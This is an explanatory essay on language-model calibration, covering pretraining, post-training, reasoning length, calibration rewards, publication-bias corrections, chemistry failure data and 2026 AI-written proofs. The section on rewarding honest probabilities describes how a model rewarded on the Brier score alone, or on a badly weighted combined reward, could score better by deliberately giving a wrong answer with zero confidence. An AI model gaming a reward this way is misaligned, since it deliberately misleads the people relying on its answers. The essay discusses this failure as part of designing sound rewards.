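Training partly determines whether a model learns about the actual effects of treatments or only about the effects that get published. Pretraining tends to make a model calibrated and post-training tends to reduce that calibration, although calibration isn't usually the goal of either.

### Why predicting text can produce calibration

In pretraining, a model's loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. Suppose that, over many questions, a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70%, but the text contains that answer only 60% of the time. If we treat all other answers as a single alternative, the average loss is 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673, and no other value would do better, because the logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule. A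 miscalibrated model can therefore reduce its loss with a simple adjustment, which is the kind of change pretraining searches for.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend this argument from single tokens to whole answers. They draw 50 answers to each question and group them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The share of answers in the largest group, a measure of output consistency, is the model's confidence. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment like the one above would reduce its loss. They assume that pretraining finds every such adjustment that is easy to learn.

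Some adjustments are hard to learn because a model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as the final answer, it has to change the probabilities of its first word. It can do that only if it already has some internal estimate of how likely it is to end up at "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues prove a simplified version of this step, so the full explanation is still a conjecture. It makes three predictions:

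- Base models, with no post-training, should be calibrated when they answer directly.
- Post-training on rewards can break calibration, because it no longer minimises the loss.
- Step-by-step reasoning can break it too, because the model can't tell in advance where the reasoning will lead.

More than 650 experiments tested these predictions on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, so a model that answered few questions correctly could be as well calibrated as one that answered many correctly.

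To test the proposed mechanism more directly, the researchers trained a small add-on to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how each model's answers would be distributed. Models were better calibrated in the settings where the add-on learned this easily.

When base models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 scatter among wrong ones, the confidence is 60%, but the most common answer is right. This happened on most problems, so accuracy was close to 100% and confidence was well below it. This miscalibration is fairly harmless, because the 60% would still be a good estimate of the chance that a single attempt was right.

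### Agreement with the text and agreement with the truth

The argument shows only that a model's probabilities should match the answers in text like its training text. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) states that confidence will be well calibrated if the training data is representative of the task. Nakkiran and colleagues accept that their theory allows miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Similarly, a model could match the earlier example's published record, in which 79% of hypotheses are true, when the right figure is 30%.

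Training may also do little for calibration on subjects that the text rarely covers. Adjusting from 70% to 60% lowers the loss by 0.023 per question, but if such questions make up a millionth of the training text, it lowers the average loss by only 0.000000023. Pretraining may therefore never learn the adjustment unless it also helps on other subjects. The results on SimpleQA, one of the two factual question sets, are encouraging because the base models were generally well calibrated on it, even though its compilers chose questions that were hard for earlier OpenAI models. But those questions are about things that people have written down, so the results may not extend to facts missing from the text.

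Some evidence also suggests that predicting text favours the truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) argues that false statements tend to occur together, so a model can predict text better by tracking whether a document is reliable. In a collection of news articles, about 2% of events were labelled as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both given this label about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, which is a weak guide to whether the article is wrong.

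*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested this with artificial training text in which each problem appeared twice, once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one. A model that matched the text would give the correct answer half the probability. Models with up to 3 billion parameters gave it about 5 points more than half, but about 7 points less when the wrong answers followed a learnable pattern.

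Random mistakes are hard to predict, so a model has some reason to favour the consistent answer. But publication bias is a regular pattern in which results get published, and a model that learns this pattern will predict journal text better.

### How rewards damage calibration

Suppose a model has two possible answers to a question, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other with a 40% chance. If it gives them in those proportions, it will be right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If it always gives the first, it will be right 60% of the time. A reward for correct answers therefore pushes the model towards always giving the first answer, which makes its output 100% consistent although it is only 60% accurate.

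Nakkiran and colleagues found that many post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. The clearest comparison was between the base Mistral-7B model, a version trained further on example conversations, and that second version after additional training on preferences between pairs of answers. Only the last was badly miscalibrated. Training on example conversations uses the same loss as pretraining, so the change of training goal seems to have caused the miscalibration, rather than further training itself.

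Rewards based on automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right, can also harm calibration. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, show mathematically that raising accuracy can conflict with reducing calibration error. When they trained the two separately, accuracy stayed about the same and overconfidence fell greatly. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) traces the problem to a common training algorithm that computes its updates from rewards alone, and reports high accuracy and good calibration after changing the algorithm. The damage therefore seems avoidable, at least in mathematics and programming, where most of these tests took place.

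Some of the damage to calibration is also easy to repair after training. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) finds that training on human preferences squeezes a model's token-level uncertainty into a narrow range, whether or not the answers are right. Rescaling the scores on 790 questions cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.182 to 0.021. But the Brier score only fell from 0.285 to 0.247, hardly better than giving every answer 50%. Rescaling can't change the order of the scores, which were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.599).

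Post-trained models also seem to be more confident in their own answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes research in which models were significantly more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) treats this as a basic cause of miscalibration in chat models and proposes changing how people question the model, which requires no retraining. It also cites earlier work in which post-trained models' stated percentages were better calibrated than their token probabilities, so post-training may damage one measure of confidence much more than another.

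### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. This often raises accuracy, but a long argument for a wrong answer could also raise the model's confidence in it.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, tested models on sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The scientists who wrote these reports labelled many statements with low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers hid the labels and asked models to supply them. The best model without web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.2% for three people with no expertise in climate science. The longer Gemini 2.5 Flash was allowed to reason, the more it overstated the scientists' confidence, and beyond a modest amount of reasoning its accuracy stopped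 improving or fell.

With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information may matter more than length of reasoning. However, the IPCC prints each label directly after its sentence, so the search could have found the answer. The test also measures agreement with experts' confidence rather than how often the statements prove true, so a calibrated model could fail it if the experts were too cautious.

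*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) likewise finds that longer reasoning can raise confidence more than accuracy, but limits the claim to small models and problems designed to trap them. The Metaculus bots that reasoned more did better in all eight comparisons, on a score that penalises overconfidence. Reasoning probably helps more when a question can be worked out from the available information than when it depends on a fact the model never learned.

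Part of the disagreement may come from confusing two probabilities. *CALIBER* (2026) separates a model's confidence before reasoning, which should match its chance of solving the problem, from its confidence afterwards, which should match the chance that this particular answer is right. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, its confidence beforehand should be 60%. Afterwards, its confidence should perhaps be 95% for an answer that passed a check and 10% for one that ended in a contradiction. Training each estimate on its own target improved calibration without much loss of accuracy.

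### Rewarding honest probabilities

Developers can also make calibration part of the reward by having the model state the probability that its answer is right and scoring that probability with a proper scoring rule. If this is the only reward, the model can improve its score by giving an obviously wrong answer. For example, if its best answer has a 60% chance of being right and it reports 60%, its expected Brier score is 0.24. If it gives an obviously wrong answer and reports 0%, it gets a perfect score of 0.

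*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method that rewards both correctness and calibration. A simple version gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score. A model that is right with probability p and honestly reports p then has an expected reward of

p − p(1 − p) = p²

Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer, minus the Brier score of its stated confidence. If its most likely answer has a 60% chance of being right, giving that answer with 60% confidence earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and reporting its true confidence. If the reward subtracted three times the Brier score, the honest answer would earn 0.6 − 0.72 = −0.12 on average, and the deliberately wrong one would be better. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning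 for confidence calibration* (2026) warns that combined rewards can encourage wrong answers in this way.

The method also works on forecasts. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained versions of a model on several scoring rules and tested them on 965 new questions. Every version had a lower Brier score and ECE than the original model. The version trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and AUROC, and the one trained on the logarithmic score had the lowest ECE.

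A model can only learn from probabilities it tries, so one that says 95% nearly every time seldom learns that 60% would have earned a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore first trains the model to use a wider range of probabilities, based on how often its own attempts succeed. This improved both calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks.

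### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

A model trained this way may have learned to recognise its own mistakes, or it may have learned only how often it is right on certain kinds of question. To find out which, Yax and colleagues trained ten small open-weight models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model had to predict the probability it would give to the correct option. The test questions came from topics left out of the training, such as ophthalmology in the medical set.

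Before training, the models' stated percentages had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of training, because the researchers read the later predictions from the models' internal activity instead of asking for a percentage. Correlation is also closer to a measure of discrimination (whether confidence is higher for correct answers) than of calibration (whether confidence matches the share of answers that are correct).

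On the medical questions, one Qwen model's predictions of its accuracy correlated more strongly with its output consistency (0.94) than with its actual accuracy (0.81). Yax and colleagues measure consistency from 0, when all the options are equally likely, to 1, when the model always chooses the same one. A model that gives one of four options a 95% probability and splits the rest evenly scores 0.82, whether that option is right or wrong. On many questions, the Qwen model's accuracy was close to zero because it reliably chose the same wrong option. Yet it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of chance, and its confidence was high on many of those questions.

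The result was the opposite in arithmetic, where the same model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The test topic was easy multiplication, and the training topics included harder multiplication and easy addition, so the test questions closely resembled the training questions. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their predictions followed consistency again. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training questions, the more closely the predictions followed consistency.

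On science and medicine, the models also learned early in training to use consistency as a guide. With more training, they learned how accurate they were on individual training questions, but this did not carry over to new topics. Yax and colleagues compare this later learning to knowing someone's taste in films, which is little help in guessing their taste in food.

Consistency is still a useful guide, because a model usually gives the right answer repeatedly on a subject it has learned well. But as Yax and colleagues point out, a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and there may be no internal difference between the two. If published studies report only a drug's successes, a model trained on them could form a firm false belief about the drug. Calibration training on a few thousand questions from well-documented subjects would then leave the model just as confident about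 the drug.

The experiment covered only small models that answered without reasoning. A larger model that can reason might, for example, notice that all its evidence comes from company-funded trials. But *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports results in the same direction for models including GPT-4o. Their reported confidence better predicted whether they would commit to an answer than whether the answer was right.

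### Judging biological hypotheses

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on scientific results. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, has about 96,000 training hypotheses from three areas of biology: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes those cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are linked to human traits. A typical hypothesis is that a particular drug increases the activity of a particular gene in one type of cell. The model sees up to 16 related experimental results and gives the probability that the hypothesis is true.

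The data for the first two areas come from large screens that record every measurement, including null results, so they largely avoid publication bias. The data for the third come from a catalogue of published associations, which contains few negative results. In all three areas, the researchers chose the hypotheses so that half were true.

Ibis0 is a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, trained on these hypotheses in three versions. Two give a probability, one after written reasoning and one without it, and are trained with a reward based on the Brier score. The third is a classifier that outputs a number directly and is trained on the logarithmic loss. The table shows averages over 6,000 test hypotheses.

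| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.270 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.752 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.033 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.820 |
| 50% every time | 0.250 | 0 | 0.500 |

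GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 were fairly good at telling true hypotheses from false ones, but their Brier scores were no better than a base-rate forecaster's. Igoe and colleagues call them underconfident because they gave hypotheses too low a chance of being true. Training corrected most of this underconfidence and improved the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Reasoning helped Qwen3 before training but not afterwards.

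The frontier models' low probabilities may have been more sensible than they look. In the original data, only about 9% of the drug measurements were significant, and cells needed the gene in 9.7% of gene and cell combinations. Most of the drug evidence shown to the models was also inconclusive. A forecaster who knew this and assigned 9% to every drug hypothesis would have a Brier score of 0.08 on the original data but 0.42 on the balanced test. Claude did much better on the genetic associations, with a Brier score of 0.202. But when the researchers told models to start from 50%, calibration improved only modestly and discrimination got worse, so the unusual base rate can't be the whole explanation.

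A model can forecast well and still overreact to evidence. Igoe and colleagues compared how far each result moved a model's probability with how far it should have moved it. Untrained Qwen3, answering without reasoning, reacted about eight times too strongly. The Ibis0 version without reasoning reacted by close to the right amount. The classifier had the best Brier score but still reacted more than twice as strongly as it should have. It may have learned more about which hypotheses tend to be true than about how to weigh results.

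To see what carries over to a new field, the researchers trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third. They split the improvement in Brier score into a part due to calibration and a part due to discrimination. The last two columns show how much of each part the classifier kept, compared with one trained on all three fields.

| Area left out of training | Brier, untrained | Brier, trained on the other two | Brier, trained on all three | Calibration gain kept | Discrimination gain kept |
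|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 | 86% | 10% |
| Genes that cells need | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 | 64% | 0% |
| Genetic associations | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 | 58% | −7% |

Most of the calibration carried over to the new area, where the model gave probabilities of a more sensible size. But essentially none of the discrimination carried over, so the model was no better at picking out the true hypotheses. It beat a forecaster who always says 50% only on the genes that cells need.

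Even the calibration result is probably too favourable, because half of the hypotheses were true in every area. A model could achieve much of its calibration by learning to keep its probabilities near 50% on average, which would also help in any other area where half of the hypotheses are true. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the transfer. If only 9% of hypotheses in the new area were true, probabilities averaging 50% would be 41 percentage points too high on average.

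*BaseCal* (2026) gives an example of this failure. Temperature scaling makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by the same factor. It worked poorly when researchers fitted it to one set of questions and applied it to another on which the model's accuracy differed. A scientist in a new field seldom knows what share of its hypotheses are true. Igoe and colleagues' data would allow a harder test, in which a model trained on two balanced areas judges drug effects at their natural rate of about 9%.

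## Correcting for missing data

A model can be calibrated on well-documented subjects and badly overconfident elsewhere. Correcting this requires some information about the missing cases. Some methods use existing data and an assumption about how cases were selected, while others need new results, either from a random sample or from researchers who record their failures.

### Reweighting for a different mix of questions

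Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put intervals around its new predictions. Suppose a model predicts the percentage of patients who will respond to a treatment, and researchers know the true figures for 1,000 past predictions. They find the margin that would have been wide enough for 90% of those predictions, say 10 points either way, and apply it to each new one. If the new cases come from the same source as the old ones, about 90% of the intervals will contain the true figure. This holds even for a poor model, though its intervals will be wider.

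The guarantee fails if the mix of questions changes. Suppose 950 of the past predictions were about common diseases and 50 about rare ones, and the 10-point margin was wide enough for 92% of the common cases and 52% of the rare ones. If half of the new questions are about rare diseases, only 72% of the intervals will contain the right answer.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) corrects for this by weighting each past error by the share of that type of case among the new questions, divided by its share among the old ones. Here the weight is 10 for rare diseases (50% divided by 5%) and 0.53 for common ones (50% divided by 95%). The margin then widens until it covers 90% of the weighted cases. If the model had been more accurate on rare diseases than on common ones, the margin would have narrowed instead.

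Researchers tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, using intervals meant to contain 90% of the results. Ordinary intervals contained 90.2% when the test cases resembled the earlier ones, but only 82.2% when the mix of cases changed. Weighting raised this to 90.8%. Weights estimated from the data worked equally well, and estimating them requires examples of the new cases but not their results.

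Large weights make the data less informative. The usual formula for the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², which comes to about 190 for the 1,000 past predictions above. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one group has a weight of about 21. Some guarantees are then only as strong as they would be for a sample 21 times smaller.

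The method also assumes that cases with the same recorded features have the same distribution of outcomes in the old and new data. Like other forms of weighting, it can therefore correct for selection by topic but not by result.

*KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the method also usually assumes overlap. If none of the 1,000 past cases had involved a rare disease, no finite weight could make them represent a case that did. When a new question accounts for more than a tenth of the total weight, the formula gives an infinitely wide 90% interval, which is useless but not misleading. Estimated weights can hide the problem. One of Tibshirani and colleagues' estimation methods sometimes produced infinite weights, so they capped the weights. A cap keeps the interval finite, but the guarantee doesn't apply where there is no overlap.

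Even with the right weights, the guarantee holds only on average. The intervals could contain 98% of the answers for common diseases and 82% for rare ones. Calculating a separate margin from the 50 rare-disease cases would fix this, but it wouldn't be possible without those cases.

### Estimating selection from the literature

*Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) models each study as having a true effect and a noisy result, with a chance of publication that depends on the result. It offers two ways to estimate how strong that dependence is.

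One correction method uses replications. Suppose researchers run many studies and repeat each one at the same sample size. If 200 pairs have a significant first result and a nonsignificant second one, chance should produce about 200 pairs in the reverse order. But if journals publish every significant first result and only 10% of nonsignificant ones, readers will find 200 pairs of the first kind and about 20 of the second. From this ratio, they can infer that significant results are ten times as likely to be published. Using replication projects in psychology and experimental economics, Andrews and Kasy estimated that significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published.

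This method assumes that the replication's result has no effect on which pairs the analyst sees. The assumption is reasonable for a project that replicates a fixed list of studies, but it fails if journals publish only replications that contradict the original study.

The other method compares small studies with large ones, so it needs no replications. Results from small studies should be more scattered than those from large ones but have the same average. If nearly all the published small studies report large effects, small studies that found weaker effects are probably missing. In research on minimum wages, Andrews and Kasy found that studies reporting a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to be published as those with nonsignificant results. In research on treating children for worms, nonsignificant results seemed more likely to be published, but the estimate was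 too uncertain to rule out no bias.

Comparing studies in this way assumes that small and large studies investigate effects of similar size. But researchers who expect a small effect may plan a larger study to detect it. Small studies would then investigate larger true effects on average, and someone using this method could mistake that difference for publication bias.

Both methods estimate only the ratio between publication rates, but that is enough to correct the running example. Counting each published null nine times brings the share of true hypotheses back to 30%. The ratio doesn't determine how many results are missing. The same published results could come from 100 tested hypotheses, with journals publishing 90% of positives and 10% of nulls, or from 1,000, with journals publishing 9% and 1%. The correction also requires overlap, so it fails if journals publish no nulls.

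The same correction is right for a language model only if the model absorbed the published record without allowing for publication bias. In that case, dividing the odds by nine correctly turns a probability of 79% into 30%. But if the model had already allowed for some of the bias and gave 50%, the correction would lower its answer to 10%. Nobody has measured how much of this bias models inherit, so measuring a model's errors directly is safer.

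### Auditing a random sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a model's predictions for many cases with the true outcomes for a small random sample. The formula for an average, which they trace to older work on survey sampling, is

corrected estimate = mean prediction over all cases + mean of (outcome − prediction) over the audited cases

Suppose a register lists 10,000 studies and a model gives each one a 79% chance of success. Researchers choose 50 at random, obtain their results and find that 15 succeeded, or 30%. The model's average error on the audited studies is 30 − 79 = −49 points, so the corrected estimate is 79 − 49 = 30%. The 95% margin of error is

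1.96 × √(variance of (outcome − prediction) / n + variance of predictions / N)

where n is the number of audited studies and N is the number in the register. The predictions are all the same, so the second term is zero and the first is 0.21/50. The margin is about 13 points, giving a range of 17% to 43%. That is wide, but it clearly rules out 79%.

In this case the model added nothing, because the audit alone would have given the same estimate and margin. A model that was better at telling successes from failures would help. Suppose it gave 97% to two-fifths of the studies and 67% to the rest, which still averages 79%. In the audit, 13 of the 20 studies given 97% succeeded, compared with 2 of the 30 given 67%. The estimate is still 30%, but the margin falls to 11 points, about what an audit of 71 studies would achieve without a model. The model's average overconfidence doesn't distort the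 estimate, because the audit measures it and the formula removes it.

Poor predictions that vary a lot without following the outcomes can make the margin of error wider than it would be from the audit alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the predictions according to their quality.

The method calibrates the model overall but can leave it wrong within each group. Subtracting 49 points from every prediction would give 48% and 18% for the two groups, whereas the audit found success rates of 65% and 7%. Calibrating the model within each group would require auditing enough studies from each. The number needed hardly depends on the size of the register. If the success rate were 30%, reducing the margin of error to 5 points without using a model's predictions would take about 320 audited studies per group.

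An audit solves the overlap problem for every study on the register, because each has a known chance of selection. But the results can be hard to get. If researchers never replied about 10 of the 50 studies, and 12 of the other 40 had succeeded, the success rate in the sample could be anywhere from 24% to 44%, even before allowing for sampling error. Auditors can avoid this problem if a regulator already holds the results, as the FDA did for the antidepressant trials, but in economics they would have to ask the researchers.

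### Experiments with real and simulated participants

van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, apply the same idea to randomised experiments. A model predicts how every participant would respond, and the researchers collect real responses from only some of them. Suppose the model predicts that a message will raise support for a policy by 6 points. Among the people who actually respond, it also predicts 6 points, but the real effect is 3. Subtracting the 3-point error gives a corrected effect of 3 points. van Loon and Kanopka show that, if the experiment is designed properly, estimates of this kind are unbiased and can be more precise than those from the human responses alone.

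Halving GPT-4's exaggerated effects would assume that the model will exaggerate by the same amount in the next experiment. The combined method instead measures the error in that experiment. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that a model's success on past experiments can't rule out systematic bias in a new one. They prefer statistical correction with human data, but warn that it may save little because people's behaviour varies widely.

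With the best weighting, unlimited predictions can reduce the number of human participants needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between predicted and actual responses. A correlation of 0.3 would reduce it by only 9%. The correlation of 0.85 reported for GPT-4 is for average effects across experiments, so it does not show how well the model predicts individuals.

### Training on failed experiments

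Auditing corrects a model's average after training. Adding failures to the training data could also teach the model which attempts are likely to fail. Much of the evidence comes from chemistry, where laboratory notebooks record attempts that are never published in journals. *Guiding materials discovery using reaction informatics* describes early work with archived reactions in which leaving out the failures made models overconfident.

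Chemists also choose a narrow range of experiments to begin with. *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) examined crystals made with organic compounds called amines and found that 17% of the amines appeared in 79% of the published structures. To test whether the popular amines worked better, the researchers ran 548 experiments with randomly chosen quantities and acidity. They obtained at least one good crystal from 17 of 27 popular amines and 21 of 28 others, so popularity did not predict success.

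They then trained simple models on either the random experiments or ones that chemists had chosen, and tested both on 110 new random experiments.

| Training data | Reactions | Accuracy | AUROC | Share of successes identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by chemists | 467 | 69% | 0.64 | 46% |
| Chosen at random | 370 | 79% | 0.80 | 85% |

Both training sets included failures, so unpublished failures can't explain the difference. The chemists had nearly always used the same acidity, so the model trained on their choices had little information about other conditions. It predicted failure for all 23 test reactions on which the two models disagreed, but 16 of them worked. Selection in the training data can therefore make a model underestimate the chance of success as well as overestimate it.

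The test may favour random training data because the test reactions were random too. Schrier and Norquist, who co-wrote the paper, say in *Rolling the dice again* that random choice is better than relying on people, but not necessarily the best way to build a training set.

Beker, Roszak and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, studied a common reaction for joining two molecules. They trained models on 16,748 published examples to predict which base and solvent chemists had used. Always choosing the most popular type of base was right 76.8% of the time, and the best of the standard models was right 80.6% of the time. For solvents, divided into six types, the figures were 29.8% and 51.7%. Beker and colleagues conclude that the models did little better than popularity, which seems fair for bases but too harsh for solvents. The test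 measured how well the models matched chemists' habits, not whether they picked the solvent that worked best. The published data seldom show how a different solvent would have performed.

More recent work trains models directly on failures. Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, started with a language model trained on patented reactions. Further training on 22 successful reactions left its accuracy at 54.9%. Rewarding it using a second model, trained on those successes and 748 failures, raised accuracy to 58.6%. With 220 successes, however, ordinary training on successes reached 68.5%, while the method using failures reached only 63.2%. On real screening experiments, the model's top ten answers included the right one for 44.1% of test questions, up from 42.7%.

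Failures therefore seem most useful when successes are scarce. But Toniato and colleagues measured accuracy only on successful reactions, so their results do not show whether the model got better at recognising failures or became less overconfident.

Igoe and colleagues' experiment with biological screens is more direct evidence that training on null results can improve calibration, though only on a test where half the hypotheses were true.

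Robots can also run thousands of reactions and record every outcome. *Scaling High-Throughput Experimentation Unlocks Robust Reaction-Outcome Prediction* trained models on up to 100,000 such reactions. In a test of choosing which reactions to run, 87.1% of the models' choices succeeded, compared with 60.8% of those made by chemists with PhD-level training. But even complete laboratory records can be selective. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules* analyses 66,000 experiments from a service that chemists mostly used for reactions that had already failed once. A model trained on these records could underestimate how often ordinary reactions work.

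### Inferring the failures

New experiments are expensive, so *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Boser, Spies and Glorius, 2026) tries to infer missing failures from published successes. The method starts with a set of known successes and a set of reactions whose outcomes are hidden. It mixes some of the known successes into the second set as "spies", then trains a model to separate the remaining known successes from everything in that set. The spies' scores indicate how the model scores hidden successes, so the method labels reactions that score below nearly all the spies as failures.

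They tested the method on complete screening data by hiding the outcomes of some reactions and removing the known failures from the rest. In one dataset, 91% of the reactions the method labelled as failures had failed, and it found 66% of the hidden failures. Models trained on successes alone were less accurate than models trained on all the data. Adding the inferred failures closed 33% to 75% of that gap across four datasets. In the most varied dataset, the average error in predicted yield fell from 27.9 to 12.3 percentage points, compared with about 7 for a model trained on all the data.

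The method assumes that every success has the same chance of being reported, so that

P(reported) = c × P(works)

where c is the share of successes that get reported. If the assumption holds, reactions with higher scores are more likely to work, so the model can rank them without knowing c. But a reaction with a 36% chance of being reported has a 40% chance of working if c is 90%, and a 72% chance if c is 50%. Calibration therefore depends on a number that the published successes don't contain.

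The simulation satisfied this assumption because the researchers hid outcomes at random. Real chemists are probably more likely to report successes with fashionable materials, so the method could mistake an unreported success with a less fashionable material for a failure. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* warns that models trained on selected data make confident mistakes about unfamiliar molecules, and that standard measures of uncertainty can't detect when missing examples make a prediction unreliable.

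### What registers and null-result databases can supply

A trial register lists studies before anyone knows their results, which makes it a good source for a random audit. It also shows how many results are missing and which outcomes researchers planned to measure. However, it doesn't contain unposted results or unregistered studies.

A missing result also means different things in different registers. A model that assumed missing results were negative would nearly always have been right about the unpublished antidepressant trials, but it would often be wrong about the economics register, where many of the missing results never existed.

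Null-result databases contain the outcomes themselves, but usually only those that researchers choose to submit. In the running example, adding 30 of the 63 unpublished nulls to the published record would lower the apparent share of true hypotheses from 79% to 42%, still above the true 30%. If the database also accepted nulls from other projects, for a total of 200 nulls, the apparent share would fall to 12%. To calibrate a model, the developer also needs to know how many positive results came from the same set of tests.

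Published papers already contain some evidence of failure, but it is hard to find. *Text-mined dataset of solid-state syntheses with impurity phases using Large Language Model* collects 80,806 published recipes for making materials and records the unwanted by-products. The dataset is useful for predicting what can go wrong, but it leaves out attempts that never led to a paper.

A record of failure is also more useful if it explains what happened. Lee distinguishes flawed experiments from sound experiments that found no effect, with a third category for cases where nobody can tell. A model that confuses them could learn that a drug doesn't work when the trial was too small. Lee proposes testing this by giving models different background information before they predict the outcomes of clinical trials. Some would be given only related successes, some only failures, and some both, with or without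 an explanation of each failure. The proportions would also matter, because a model shown ten failures and no successes might become too pessimistic. Choosing records at random from a register would avoid this.

A model that used the overall failure rate for drug candidates could avoid being too optimistic on average, even without seeing any individual failures. Lee cites an estimate that more than 90% of drug candidates that enter clinical trials never win approval. The model would need more detailed evidence to predict which drugs will fail.

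## Questions no human can yet answer

Nobody has the answer to an open mathematical problem, unlike the result of an unpublished trial, which auditors can recover because somebody has it on file. AI systems settled many such problems in 2026, so human text clearly doesn't limit what a model can find out. It is harder to tell whether models can judge how likely an unproved claim is to be true.

### Proofs that nobody had written

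On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that anyone can calculate from a small square grid of numbers. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant of a large grid using only addition and multiplication, but the proofs establish that there are none for the permanent. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof shows that calculating the permanent of an n × n grid takes at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps, for some constant c. This eventually exceeds any fixed power n^k, because n^k equals exp(k log n).

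Earlier that month, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model found the proof on the third day of a run. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. An ordinary computer can read the bit that most influences the quantum computer's answer, then the next most influential, and soon estimate that answer.

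These proofs go beyond anything in the training text, but they still depend on it. PSI's proof builds on earlier ideas from several mathematicians, and a theorem follows from axioms people wrote down long ago. A model can settle a conjecture by reasoning from those axioms, but it can't find out that way whether an unpublished drug trial succeeded. The proofs are therefore strong evidence about questions a model can answer by reasoning, but much weaker evidence about questions that need new observations.

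### How a proof checker supplies the answer

Scoring a model's probabilities requires knowing which claims are true, and in mathematics a computer program can now supply that information. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the standard definition of a formal proof as a list of statements, each either an axiom or a consequence of two earlier statements. If "A" and "if A, then B" are already on the list, the next line can be "B". A program can check every line this way without understanding the subject.

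Anthropic, OpenAI and PSI all used a proof checker called Lean. Researchers can label a conjecture true when Lean accepts a proof of it, and false when Lean accepts a proof of its negation, without anyone knowing the answer first. 张 (2026) reports in a Chinese news article, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, that Lean had checked Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP before any mathematician had gone through all of it.

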